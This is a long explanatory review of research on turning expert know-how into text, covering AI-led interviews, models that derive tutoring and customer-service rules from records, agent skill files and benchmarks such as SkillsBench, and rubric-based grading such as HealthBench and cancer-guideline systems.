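In the 85 per cent of errors classed as elicitation gaps, the person had often said something relevant, but it was too general to settle the question or pointed to the wrong answer. The blind audit's figures imply that about 230 of the 453 errors had some relevant material in the transcript, while the first audit found evidence that could have led to the right answer for only 68. The first audit's rules explain much of the difference. Under those rules, a passage doesn't count as evidence if it supports the wrong answer just as well, and an error is an elicitation gap if the person's choice contradicts what they said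 in the interview.

No human checked the audits. A second model, from OpenAI, agreed with 91 per cent of Claude's labels in the first audit and attributed slightly more of the errors to elicitation gaps than Claude did (90.5 per cent). Both models could be wrong in the same way, but the accuracy scores don't depend on either of them.

Another possible explanation is that many participants had no settled policy for the interview to find. Each of five pairs of questions posed the same kind of trade-off in two forms, and participants took the same side both times in only 33 per cent of pairs. Some of this inconsistency may be a reasonable response to the details of each question, but if people decide such things on the spot, even a perfect interview couldn't predict what they will do.

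The interviews did reveal something about the participants' personalities. When GPT-5 had two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, adding the adaptive follow-ups raised its success rate from 33 to 54 per cent. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies".

### How much carries over to experts

The study was about personal values rather than professional skill, so interviews with surgeons or engineers would not necessarily miss 85 per cent as well. Professionals are probably more consistent, because their decisions usually have better and worse answers and they have made similar ones many times. The interviewer's instructions were also to build up a complete picture of the person, and didn't specify which decisions the interview should help predict. Someone interviewing a doctor about sepsis would know the topic in advance and ask about it.

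The problem with general statements probably remains when a language model conducts the interview. A nurse may sincerely say that patient safety matters most, but that won't tell a trainee which of two patients to see first. Beilock and Carr's expert golfers were also better at giving generalities than particulars.

Asking about real events, as interviewers do in the critical decision method, should help but may not be enough. In their fixed questions, Su and colleagues also asked about real events, such as a time when the person had broken one of their own rules. GPT-5 quoted the answers to these questions more often than the answers to the adaptive ones, but its predictions were no better. Su and colleagues suggest using short scenarios that closely resemble the decisions of interest. MYCIN's builders did much the same when they tested the program on new cases.

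Su and colleagues' method would also work for professional skill. A hospital could have a model interview 40 triage nurses, who decide how urgently each patient needs care, and then ask each nurse to rank the same 25 written cases. If a second model matched the nurses' rankings no better with the transcripts than without them, the interviews would have added nothing to the information the model already had. The comparison with the majority answer would need a different interpretation, though, because a hospital writing a guide usually wants what good nurses have in common. It wouldn't matter if the interviews failed to capture how each nurse differs from the others.

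### Whose words end up in the text

Because models write fluently, an expert may accept a model's wording without noticing that it doesn't describe what they do. Something like this happened in Korn and colleagues' interviews. When the chatbot asked one student to describe how a customer would make a booking, the student wasn't sure and asked for help, and the chatbot wrote out the steps itself. In other interviews it asked whether the customer would like features such as appointment reminders or a loyalty programme. Korn and colleagues note that its suggestions sometimes steered the conversation.

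This does little harm when the subject is new software, because customers may come to want a feature once they have heard of it. It is more serious when the text is supposed to record how an expert already works, because agreeing to a plausible sentence creates a false record.

Experiments on opinions suggest that people are poor at catching this. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a survey about moral questions and, after they had answered, used a magic trick to reverse two of the statements. When the researchers discussed the answers with them, 69 per cent failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts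 and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

Neither experiment involved experts describing their work. A surgeon would presumably notice if a summary reversed two steps of an operation, but might not notice if it gave the wrong reason for a step. Similarly, most people in Maier's two-cord experiment did not notice the hint that had helped them.

Suggested wording is also likely to err toward the textbook answer, which a model will tend to give when it doesn't know what an expert does. The interview is meant to find out where the expert departs from the textbook. There is a hint of this problem in Su and colleagues' 31 reasoning failures, where GPT-5 tended to predict that people would follow the rules, keep the peace and meet every obligation, when they had chosen something more pragmatic. For example, it expected people to talk things over with a friend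 who kept cancelling, but some preferred to pull back.

It seems sensible for the model to ask for the expert's own description before offering any wording, and for the final text to show which phrases came from the expert and which from the model. *Elenchus* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the model challenges the expert's statements and builds the knowledge base from the replies. This keeps the expert from simply agreeing, but persistent challenges could push them into a position they don't hold.

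The interviewer could also easily test how carefully an expert has read the summary by inserting five important mistakes before asking for approval and counting how many the expert corrects. If the expert finds only two, their approval is weak evidence that the rest of the text is accurate. Even if they find all five, the text could still omit anything that neither the expert nor the interviewer thought to mention.

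## Language models that write down rules from records of expert work

Records of an expert's work may contain what an interview misses. Goldberg's equations and the soybean rules had already shown that experts' decisions can be a better source than their explanations, but somebody first had to describe each case in numbers or a fixed list of features. A language model can read ordinary conversations and write its rules in ordinary sentences.

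In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. They had a model write guidance based on examples of how expert teachers respond to pupils' mistakes, then compared that guidance with a framework other researchers had developed by interviewing expert teachers.

### The tutoring records

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had published both the examples and the framework in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. They started with chat transcripts from a company that tutors American children in first to fifth grade, mostly in schools that serve poor families. They found students' mistakes by searching for the stock phrases tutors used in response, such as "good try" or "not quite". They collected 700 excerpts, each with the last few messages up to the mistake and the tutor's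 original reply. Experienced mathematics teachers then wrote the replies they would have given.

In one excerpt, from a lesson on multiplying whole numbers, the tutor asks for 6 × 9 + 2 and the pupil answers 99. The right answer is 56. The common mistake of adding before multiplying would give 6 × 11 = 66, not 99, so the pupil may have guessed.

The framework came from a cognitive task analysis with four teachers, two who helped develop it and two who checked it. Over several months, the first two rewrote tutors' replies and met a researcher to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. Their answers became three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options. For example, the error might be a guess or a careless slip, and the strategy might be to give a hint or simplify the question. For the answer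 of 99, a teacher might decide the pupil guessed, choose to simplify the question, and ask for 6 × 9 on its own.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the framework helped GPT-4. They recruited other teachers online to rate replies against the original tutors' replies, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The experts' replies averaged 1.02 and GPT-4's averaged 0.51. When GPT-4 first chose an error, a strategy and an intention from the lists, its average rose to 0.84. When the researchers picked the options at random, the average was 0.26.

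### From 320 exchanges to eight steps

Cho and colleagues put 320 of these exchanges, as many as would fit, into GPT-4o's prompt, each with the novice's reply and the expert's. They asked the model to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. GPT-4o could not have learned the framework in training, because its training data ended about two weeks before the framework appeared online.

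It wrote eight steps, each with a sentence or two of explanation. The teacher should find the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, explain the concept, ask questions that lead towards the answer, give an example, invite another attempt, check that the pupil has understood, and finish with encouragement.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote steps using only its general knowledge, without reading any exchanges. In a third version, it read the exchanges but had to write exactly three steps, to match the experts' framework. The researchers ran each version ten times because the wording varied.

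### Replies written by GPT-4o

In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They had expanded the definition of usefulness to include helping pupils correct themselves instead of giving them the answer.

| Who replied, and with what guidance | Average score, compared with GPT-4o without guidance |
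|---|---|
| Expert teachers | +0.04 |
| GPT-4o, steps written without records | +0.43 |
| GPT-4o, experts' framework | +0.47 |
| GPT-4o, three steps from records | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o, steps from records in any number | +0.72 |

The steps derived from records scored 0.246 points higher than the experts' framework. Requiring three steps lowered the score by 0.093, and the three-step version was not reliably better than the framework.

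For example, in reply to 6 × 9 + 2, GPT-4o without the guidance worked through the whole calculation and told the pupil the answer was 56. With the guidance, it asked the pupil for 6 × 9 and then for the result of adding 2.

Cho and colleagues also varied how many exchanges GPT-4o read. With one to three, the quality of the replies was unstable, and they scored near or below the experts' replies. With enough exchanges, they scored consistently above the experts' and then levelled off. The researchers take this learning curve as evidence that GPT-4o was learning how experts make decisions and not just copying their style. But the steps it wrote after reading no exchanges had already scored about 0.39 above the experts, so part of the rise only made up for the drop after reading one to three. Copying style could also produce such a curve, because a model might need a fair number of examples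 to pick up a style.

The main result held when GPT-4o could search all 420 training exchanges instead of reading 320, and when Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, scored the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then each repeated the whole process of writing the steps, replying and scoring. The steps from records again beat the experts' framework, but with both Claude models the three sets of model-written steps did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that reading the records had helped. The Claude models' training data also ran into 2025, so it could have included the published framework and exchanges.

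The method failed with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model. The steps it wrote from records did no better than no guidance, its three-step version did worse, and both scored below the experts' framework. Cho and colleagues conclude that the method needs a sufficiently capable model. That is plausible, but Claude 3 Haiku also wrote and scored the replies, so its steps may not have caused the low scores.

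### Replies written by novices

The second study tested the guidance on people recruited online who had never tutored mathematics. Each participant read one kind of guidance and three worked examples with explanations, except in one group, which got no guidance and saw the same examples without the explanations. Everyone then replied to five mistakes.

The researchers measured the expert–novice gap by subtracting the novice's score from the expert's score for the same mistake. For each score, they averaged the reply's ratings for usefulness and caring, but left out how human it sounded because people had written all the replies.

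| Guidance | Participants | Expert–novice gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 | 0.126 to 1.561 |
| Steps written without records | 85 | 0.482 | −0.242 to 1.207 |
| Three steps from records | 94 | 0.463 | −0.253 to 1.180 |
| Experts' framework | 87 | 0.429 | −0.277 to 1.134 |
| Steps from records in any number | 91 | −0.088 | −0.784 to 0.607 |

Novices with the eight steps from records scored slightly higher than the experts. The interval is wide, and Cho and colleagues note that it does not show the two groups were equal. But the eight steps reduced the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' framework did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The framework's own benefit is less certain, because its 0.366-point advantage over no guidance was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for participants' background.

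The comparisons with the unguided group may overstate the benefit of the guidance. The researchers recruited 100 people per group and excluded those who had not followed the instructions or had failed a question about the steps they had read. They excluded 6 to 15 people from each group with guidance but only one from the unguided group, which presumably was not asked that question. The exclusions probably matter less for the comparison between the eight steps and the framework, because the researchers excluded 9 and 13 people from those groups. However, each group saw only one version of its guidance, so the result may depend on how those two texts were worded.

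### What the scores reward

GPT-4o without guidance scored within about 0.04 points of the experts, which is surprising because the teachers in the earlier study rated experts' replies far above GPT-4's. GPT-4o is a newer model and may be a better tutor. But the scoring model may also give higher scores to replies written the way models write, and the experts' replies were often short and informal. It also seems unlikely that a page of advice could give beginners everything that teachers learned over years of work. If the gap on this scale can disappear that quickly, the scale probably leaves out much of what makes the teachers experts.

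A preference for model-written prose would matter less when comparing the eight steps with the framework, because GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies in the first study and novices wrote both in the second. Whether the scorer rewards the right qualities matters more for that comparison.

Cho and colleagues checked the scores against ratings by eight people who had tutored mathematics for an average of 35 months. They rated 40 replies, with six people rating each.

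| Quality | Rank correlation with GPT-4o's scores | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.707 | 0.775 |
| Usefulness | 0.541 | 0.618 |
| Caring | 0.787 | 0.866 |
| Sounding human | 0.533 | 0.598 |

These figures are reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can tell good replies from bad ones. They are weaker evidence that it can detect a difference of a quarter of a point, because the 40 replies ranged from novices' attempts to GPT-4o's guided replies, and such a mixed set is easier to rank. The researchers don't report the tutors' average rating for each kind of guidance, which would have been a more direct check. Agreement was also much weaker on usefulness than on caring. With only 40 replies, the true rank correlation for usefulness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7.

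The steps from records outscored the experts' framework mainly on caring. In the first study, they scored 0.448 higher for caring, 0.119 for sounding human and 0.170 for usefulness, though the difference for usefulness was not quite significant. In the second study, they reduced the gap in caring by 0.818 more than the framework did. The overall figures imply a difference of only about 0.2 for usefulness, which could easily be due to chance.

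Two novices' replies to 6 × 9 + 2 show how much tone can vary when the teaching is the same. Both asked for 6 × 9, but one began with "no, incorrect" and the other with "Nope, not quite!" and a suggestion to look at the problem together.

The extra warmth probably came from the second of the eight steps, which is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60 per cent of the replies from novices who had read this step opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent from those who had read the steps written without records. The experts' framework includes encouragement only as one option in a long list, but in many of the published examples the teachers began with "Great try!" GPT-4o therefore seems to have picked up a habit from the records that the framework gives little emphasis. This is the best evidence in the study that records can reveal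 something that interviews underemphasise.

It is less clear that this habit helps pupils. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) had people rate the original tutors' replies to 60 of the same mistakes. The raters judged 90 per cent of the replies encouraging, but found useful guidance in only 12 per cent and a clear next step for the pupil in just one.

General advice also did surprisingly well. When Cho and colleagues replaced the eight steps with tips from two American colleges' websites on correcting students, the overall scores did not differ significantly. The eight steps scored 0.40 and 0.60 higher for usefulness, but the tips scored higher for caring, significantly so in one case. The researchers argue that the records contributed practical knowledge of mathematics tutoring, and the usefulness scores support this.

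They also tried advice for tutors who help people write essays in English as a second language, including tips on vocabulary and proofreading. One set of this advice scored only 0.263 below the eight steps, which is about 0.45 above no guidance and almost level with the framework from the mathematics teachers. Much of the improvement on this scale must therefore come from something other than knowing how to teach mathematics.

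Nobody measured whether pupils learned more from any of these replies, but *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of this kind for the experts' framework. The team used the framework to build a tool that suggests replies during live tutoring, and gave it to a random half of the tutors in a trial. Of all the tutors in the trial, 783 went on to teach. Their pupils passed the lesson's short test in 66 per cent of sessions if the tutor had the tool and 62 per cent if not. With the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56 to 65 per cent.

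Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise, such as "That's a good try!", which the researchers had classified as a low-quality strategy. Pupils did not rate these tutors as significantly more caring. The trial tested a tool, so it doesn't show what tutors would have learned from reading the framework. End-of-year mathematics scores also did not improve significantly. But the results are a reason to doubt that novice tutors most need a warmer opening.

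### Do the steps explain the experts?

The study's title overstates its results. Guidance can improve replies without describing how experts think, and Cho and colleagues did not test whether their steps predict what an expert will do. The published dataset records the strategy the teacher chose for each mistake, so researchers could test whether people who have read the eight steps choose the teacher's strategy more often than people who have read the framework.

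The steps would probably not help much with that. They don't specify when to give a hint and when to work through an example, and they are the same whether the student guessed or made a careless slip. The framework requires the tutor to make these choices but doesn't explain how. The choices matter a great deal, since making them at random cut GPT-4's rating to 0.26. So an important part of the teachers' know-how seems to be missing from both texts. GPT-4 could supply it, because it did about as well with its own choices as with the teachers', but a beginner might not be able to.

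The teachers could also have given a better explanation than the framework. Its developers designed it as a set of decisions for teachers and models to make before replying, and they published definitions and examples for the types of error. Participants in the second study saw only the lists, with labels such as "right-idea" and "imprecise". A fairer comparison would have asked the teachers to write a page of advice for beginners. The lack of explanation can't be the whole reason for the result, though, because GPT-4o's three-step version explained each step and helped novices no more than the framework did.

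The records were also not independent of the framework. Before writing each reply, the teachers had labelled the error, their strategy and their intention. GPT-4o was not given these labels, but the replies it analysed came from teachers who had just gone through those three steps. Some of what it found may have been knowledge that the interviews had already helped the teachers put into words.

These records also took more work to collect than a company's ordinary files. Each reply took a teacher 2 to 10 minutes, so the 320 that GPT-4o read took roughly 11 to 53 hours of expert work. A business that already has thousands of good examples could avoid this work, but somebody would have to decide which examples were good.

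### Rules from business chats

A model's omissions are easier to spot when the rules are already known. In *Turning Conversations into Workflows*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce used customer-service chats in which people had played the agents and followed a written rule book. They asked models to reconstruct the rules from the chats alone. In one case, the time a customer had to return an item depended on membership level, from 30 days for guests to no limit for gold members.

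The method first picks out what the customer wanted and what the agent did in each chat, then selects the most typical chats for each kind of request. A model writes questions about every decision, such as what to do if the system shows no error, answers them from the chats, and then writes the rules.

To test the result, the researchers split the real rule book into all the paths a request could take. For each path, they simulated a customer, had a second model act as an agent following the reconstructed rules, and checked whether the request ended as it should. The accuracy for a request is the share of its paths that end correctly. Adding the questions and answers improved average accuracy by about 12 per cent over the baseline.

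Testing every path avoids one weakness of the tutoring study, because a missing rule produces a wrong outcome even if the text sounds sensible. But the agents were following rules that somebody had already written, so the test measures how well a model can recover explicit knowledge from behaviour. Recovering knowledge that nobody has stated may be harder.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) started with about 350,000 real transcripts of conversations with companies that use Dialpad, a business communications service. A model listed what the human agent did in each conversation, and the researchers grouped similar lists into 858 procedures. The model then turned these into skill files, written instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task.

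In another round of checks, a model fixed missing steps, contradictions and failures to verify the customer's identity, and removed poor procedures. Human experts approved 80 of the 130 skill files that passed these checks and rejected the other 38 per cent. Models can draft many files cheaply from transcripts, but experts still have to review them.

The project also had five models judge how well other models followed the skill files. All five ranked GPT-5.4 first, but the pass rates they gave it on the same conversations ranged from 34 to 59 per cent. This offers some support for Cho and colleagues, who rely mainly on comparisons between replies, but it also suggests that their absolute scores mean little.

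Messages can also help a company find the person who has the know-how, which is simpler than writing it down. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models 27,188 messages from more than seven years of a company's workplace chats on Slack. The models estimated how much employees knew about various subjects, and 27 people then rated themselves.

The best model's estimates differed from these ratings by an average of 21 percentage points. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would give an average error of 25 points, so this may be only a small improvement on guessing. The employees could also have misjudged their own knowledge. More messages from a person improved the estimates only slightly, perhaps because people mostly write about what they are working on and seldom about everything they know.

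### What records leave out

The tutoring company's transcripts recorded only the chat, and tutors often put the problem on a shared whiteboard without typing it. Cho and colleagues could use only 122 of their 280 test exchanges because the other 158 didn't contain enough information to work out the problem. They apparently did not apply this filter to the exchanges GPT-4o learned from. If the proportion was similar, more than half of those exchanges also lacked that information.

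Other cues never reached any part of the system. A teacher sitting beside the pupil who answered 99 might have seen a calculation on scrap paper, or noticed that the child had stopped paying attention. The experts who wrote replies for the dataset couldn't see these things either, so their replies could not show how a teacher uses them, and neither could more transcripts of the same kind.

Records also rarely show what the expert considered and rejected. A teacher who asks a pupil for 6 × 9 might be trying to make the problem easier or to find out whether the pupil knows the multiplication table, and would do different things next in each case. The teachers' labels for their intentions distinguish the two cases, and it would be worth testing whether GPT-4o writes better guidance when given these labels.

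The tutoring records also don't show whether the experts' replies would have helped, because no pupil ever received them. GPT-4o could learn from them only what experts would say. Customer-service transcripts are better here because they often show whether the agent solved the problem.

Rules for rare cases are the hardest to recover. Choubey and colleagues chose typical chats because agents sometimes skip steps or do them in the wrong order, so an unusual chat may contain a mistake. They acknowledge that this choice loses variety, and that it is difficult for models to distinguish a mistake from a real exception. An expert's most valuable knowledge may be in those exceptions. If an agent skipped the identity check in one chat out of 500, the transcript may not show whether the agent forgot or had already verified the customer by phone, and someone would have to ask the agent.

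## How well written know-how works for agents and novices

A written rule is useful only if it helps someone do a task better. MYCIN's rules were enough for the program but not for the students who used GUIDON, so researchers have to test a text on its intended readers. So far they have tested written know-how mostly on AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run programs, open files and work through a task in many steps. Researchers can give an agent the same task with and without a text and compare how often it succeeds.

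### What a skill file contains

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced skill files in October 2025, and the company made the format an open standard that December. Each skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, written in ordinary language. The file has a header with a name and short description, followed by the instructions. The folder can also hold reference documents and programs. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives the example of a folder of brand rules, with separate pages for documents and slides and a program for applying a template.

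An invented skill for estimating flood risk could look like this:

```
name: flood-frequency
description: Estimates how often a river floods. Use for
  questions about flood risk that involve river-flow records.

1. Find the highest flow in each year.
2. Take logarithms and fit a Pearson Type III distribution.
3. Warn the user if there are fewer than ten years of records.
```

An agent may have a large library of skills, and reading them all would fill up its prompt. According to the website for Agent Skills, an open format, the agent reads only the skills' names and descriptions when it starts. It loads a skill's instructions if the description seems to fit the task, and opens any other files as it needs them. If the description is vague, such as "helps with water data", the agent might never open the instructions, even if they are good.

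The instructions, like the Xerox technicians' tips, can be short because their reader already knows basics such as how to take a logarithm or fit a distribution.

### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested human-written skills on 87 tasks in eight fields. Agents had to find rivers at risk of flooding, for example, or schedule a factory's machines around maintenance. The researchers estimated that a specialist would need one to four hours for most of the tasks. They ran each task three times with the skills and three times without for each of 18 combinations of model and agent software, and a program checked each result.

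The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, fixing about a quarter of the failures. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the flood task, agents without the skill succeeded in only 1 of 54 runs, typically because they used a simple threshold or fitted the wrong distribution. With the skill, which named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions to call, they succeeded in 37 of 54.

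These averages probably overstate what skills do for ordinary work. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose well-written skills, which averaged 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. Some of the most successful skills also included a ready-made program or the exact file format that the test required. An agent can get the right answer by running such a program instead of following a description of the method, so not all of the gain came from know-how in words.

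Skills of short or medium length raised pass rates by about 20 points, while the longest raised them by only 0.7. However, only five tasks had skills that long, and nobody shortened those skills and retested them on the same tasks.

On 13 tasks, agents did worse with the skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so many of the drops could be chance. But Li and colleagues read the records of some runs and found recurring problems. Some skills led the agent into an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better approach the model would have chosen on its own. Others had it use a program that it couldn't fix when something went wrong. Li and colleagues recommend that skill authors state when a method doesn't apply and give a simpler alternative. Much the same information was missing from MYCIN's rules.

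### When nobody has written the right skill

SkillsBench comes with relevant skills already chosen for each task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made agents do more of the choosing, using 84 of its tasks and a collection of about 34,000 public skills.

| Skills available to Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The human-written skills for the task, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
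| The same skills, with the agent free to ignore them | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Whatever the agent found in the collection, which included the right skills | 40.1% |
| Whatever the agent found, with the right skills removed | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared when no skill had been written for the task. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse in that condition than with no skills. When Claude could choose which of the right skills to load, it loaded all of them in only 49 per cent of runs. Li and colleagues, however, had found that agents usually opened the skills and that many failures came afterwards, so the main obstacle may depend on the model and its software.

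Liu and colleagues also object that SkillsBench's skills fit its tasks too closely. For one task about flooding, three skills together gave the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days, which is close to a full solution. Li and colleagues did screen out skills that contained a task's answer, and they required each skill to cover a class of problems. A skill can meet both conditions and still fit a task too closely, because it may apply to many rivers and also contain nearly every step that one test requires.

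In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to measure the difference between giving an agent the right skill and letting it search a library, using newer models that include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. As of November 2026, they had published the design and four research tasks but no results. They describe only the purpose of the skills contributed by their collaborators, who own the text. In Collins's terms, that text is relational knowledge, which is explicit for its owners and tacit for everyone else.

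### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three models write their own skills. In one session, each model studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it. In a new session, the model then attempted the task with only that skill.

| Model | No skill | Skill the model wrote | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
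| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

This table doesn't show that the models' advice was harmful. In 10 of the 12 runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini that the researchers examined, the agent never mentioned the skill, and it couldn't have been misled by instructions it hadn't read. With Claude, writing the skill sometimes used up effort needed for the task.

Some model-written skills contained confident mistakes. One included a "critical gotcha" that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, so the agent converted them and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. But the test's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre answer too. The units may have been ambiguous and the model's guess reasonable, while the human author happened to know which units the test expected.

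Other researchers found that models' first drafts of skills made almost no difference. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 85 SkillsBench tasks. The model passed 30.6 per cent with no skill and 32.0 per cent with one it wrote itself. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment tasks, also reports that writing a skill usually didn't help when the agent had to write it and solve the task in a single attempt.

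The results changed when models could revise their drafts. In Zhang and colleagues' method, one session writes a skill and tries it out. A separate session, which can't see the skill, writes tests based on the task and the results, and explains any failures. Once the skill passes these tests, the work goes through the benchmark's own test, which returns only a pass or fail and can be used up to five times.

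With the revised skills, Claude passed 71.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 53.5 per cent with the human-written ones. The revised skills also worked for other models. Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate, for instance, rose from 10.4 to 54.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the text contained knowledge other readers could use.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can write better skills than people, but their comparison gave the agents an advantage. The agents revised each skill using results from the same task that the researchers then used to score it, so the skill might not work as well on a similar task. The human authors did not revise their skills round by round against the same model's failures. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of this research, supports the more cautious conclusion that some checking of self-written skills is usually better than none, but more checking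 does not always help.

A failed run also doesn't show whether the instruction was wrong or the agent ignored a correct one. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these cases by having a model label each instruction as followed, not followed or irrelevant to that run. In their example, a skill includes an instruction to give a total in US dollars, but all the orders are in euros, so the agent decides it doesn't need to convert anything. The instruction was correct, and the remedy is to add that it applies even when every order uses the same currency.

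Using these labels, GPT-5.5 solved 143 of 207 tasks after revision, up from 90 with its first drafts and 88 with no skill. Part of that increase could be luck, because a failed task got up to five more attempts. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five (1 − 0.8⁵). Still, two other revision methods with repeated attempts solved only 123 and 124 tasks.

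### What the models lacked

The human-written skills must have contained something that the models left out of their first drafts. A model could not have worked out some of it, such as the units a test expected. But the standard method for estimating floods is in public manuals, and a model may well have been trained on them and still not used the method.

The success of revision also suggests that missing facts were only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues' model greatly improved its skills after learning that they had failed, even though the benchmark's test never showed why. Not all of the model's knowledge came from its training, since it had some background documents from the start. But much of what it seems to have lacked at first was a sense of which details mattered for the task, which the early TEA laser builders had also lacked.

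Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training text. They found that skills raised pass rates by 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. The pattern is plausible but not well established. Zhang and colleagues found that human-written skills lowered the pass rate in natural science, though they used one model and divided the fields differently.

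### Turning expert judgement into a rubric

A program can check a flood estimate, but it can't judge whether a doctor's advice is good. To grade work like the doctor's, experts often write a rubric. They read a case, list what a good answer should include or avoid, and give each item points according to its importance. A person or a model then checks an answer against each item.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, applies this to medicine. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, with rubrics written by 262 doctors. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative items cover things a reply shouldn't do. A model decides which items a reply meets, and the score is

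(points for the items met) / (total of all the positive points)

The rubric items still need interpretation. An item about whether the evidence was sufficient for a decision, for example, doesn't specify how much is enough. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), the scoring model receives the patient's case, the answer and one item at a time, along with examples from other cases that show where to draw the line.

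Even if the scorer judges every item correctly, the total can be misleading. Suppose someone asks about a severe headache, and two replies get these scores:

| Item | Points available | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need emergency care | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks how long the headache has lasted | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives a safe dose of a painkiller | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | 2 | 2 | 0 |
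| Total | 15 | 15 (100%) | 13 (87%) |

Reply B opens with the emergency symptoms, while Reply A puts them in its fourteenth paragraph, after a long discussion of diaries. A doctor would probably call A a poor reply because a frightened patient may stop reading before reaching the warning. Adding an item worth 5 points for putting the warning first would move B ahead of A, with 18 out of 20 (90 per cent) against 15 (75 per cent). But somebody has to think of that item, and may do so only after seeing a bad reply get full marks. MYCIN's rules grew in much the same way.

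OpenAI found that its scoring model agreed with doctors on individual HealthBench items about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Agreement on individual items doesn't show that doctors would prefer the replies with the highest totals. Replies that doctors wrote without help scored well below those of the best models at the time. The models may have given better advice, but adding points for each useful item also favours long replies.

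Experts' overall verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because experts sometimes disagree. For GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, professionals compared finished pieces of work without knowing who had produced them. Two professionals agreed 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. The grader predicted which piece they would prefer instead of adding up rubric items, so this is not direct evidence about rubrics. But the results suggest that a rubric that matched an expert's preference 70 per cent of the time would do about as well as another expert. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed even when they shared a rubric.

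A rubric resembles the equations Goldberg fitted to psychologists' ratings, except that the experts choose the weights themselves. Ben-David and Mandel's students did poorly at writing out their own rules, so it might work better if experts listed the items and rated whole answers, and a researcher then fitted the weights to those ratings. This would correct badly chosen weights but would not add an item the experts had left out.

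### Cancer guidelines as rules

Before cancer treatment begins, patients need tests and scans that depend on their condition. Published guidelines describe which ones, but a program that applies the guidelines rigidly may lose the nuance of an expert's judgement. In *Expertise Is What We Want*, Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with an expert system to try to avoid this.

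A model reads the guideline and extracts the possible tests, the facts that determine who needs them, and a logical rule for each test. Experts review what it extracted. For each patient, a model then reads the medical records and answers yes, no or unknown to questions such as whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, citing the sentences it used. A doctor can correct the answers before an ordinary program applies the rules. The language model handles varied wording, which conventional expert systems could not, and the program always gives the same result given the same answers.

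The researchers tested the system on records from 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer. They ran each case twice, once with records up to diagnosis and once with records up to the start of treatment. A primary care doctor checked the output.

| | Number | Changed by the doctor | Errors by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts taken from the records | 12,532 | 260 (2.1%) | 1.3% |
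| Recommended tests and their status | 2,971 | 135 (4.5%) | 4.2% |

The last column leaves out the doctor's own mistakes and problems caused by removing patients' identities from the records. Accuracy is high for each item, but a case has many items, and the doctor made about two changes per run on average, so the system still needed checking.

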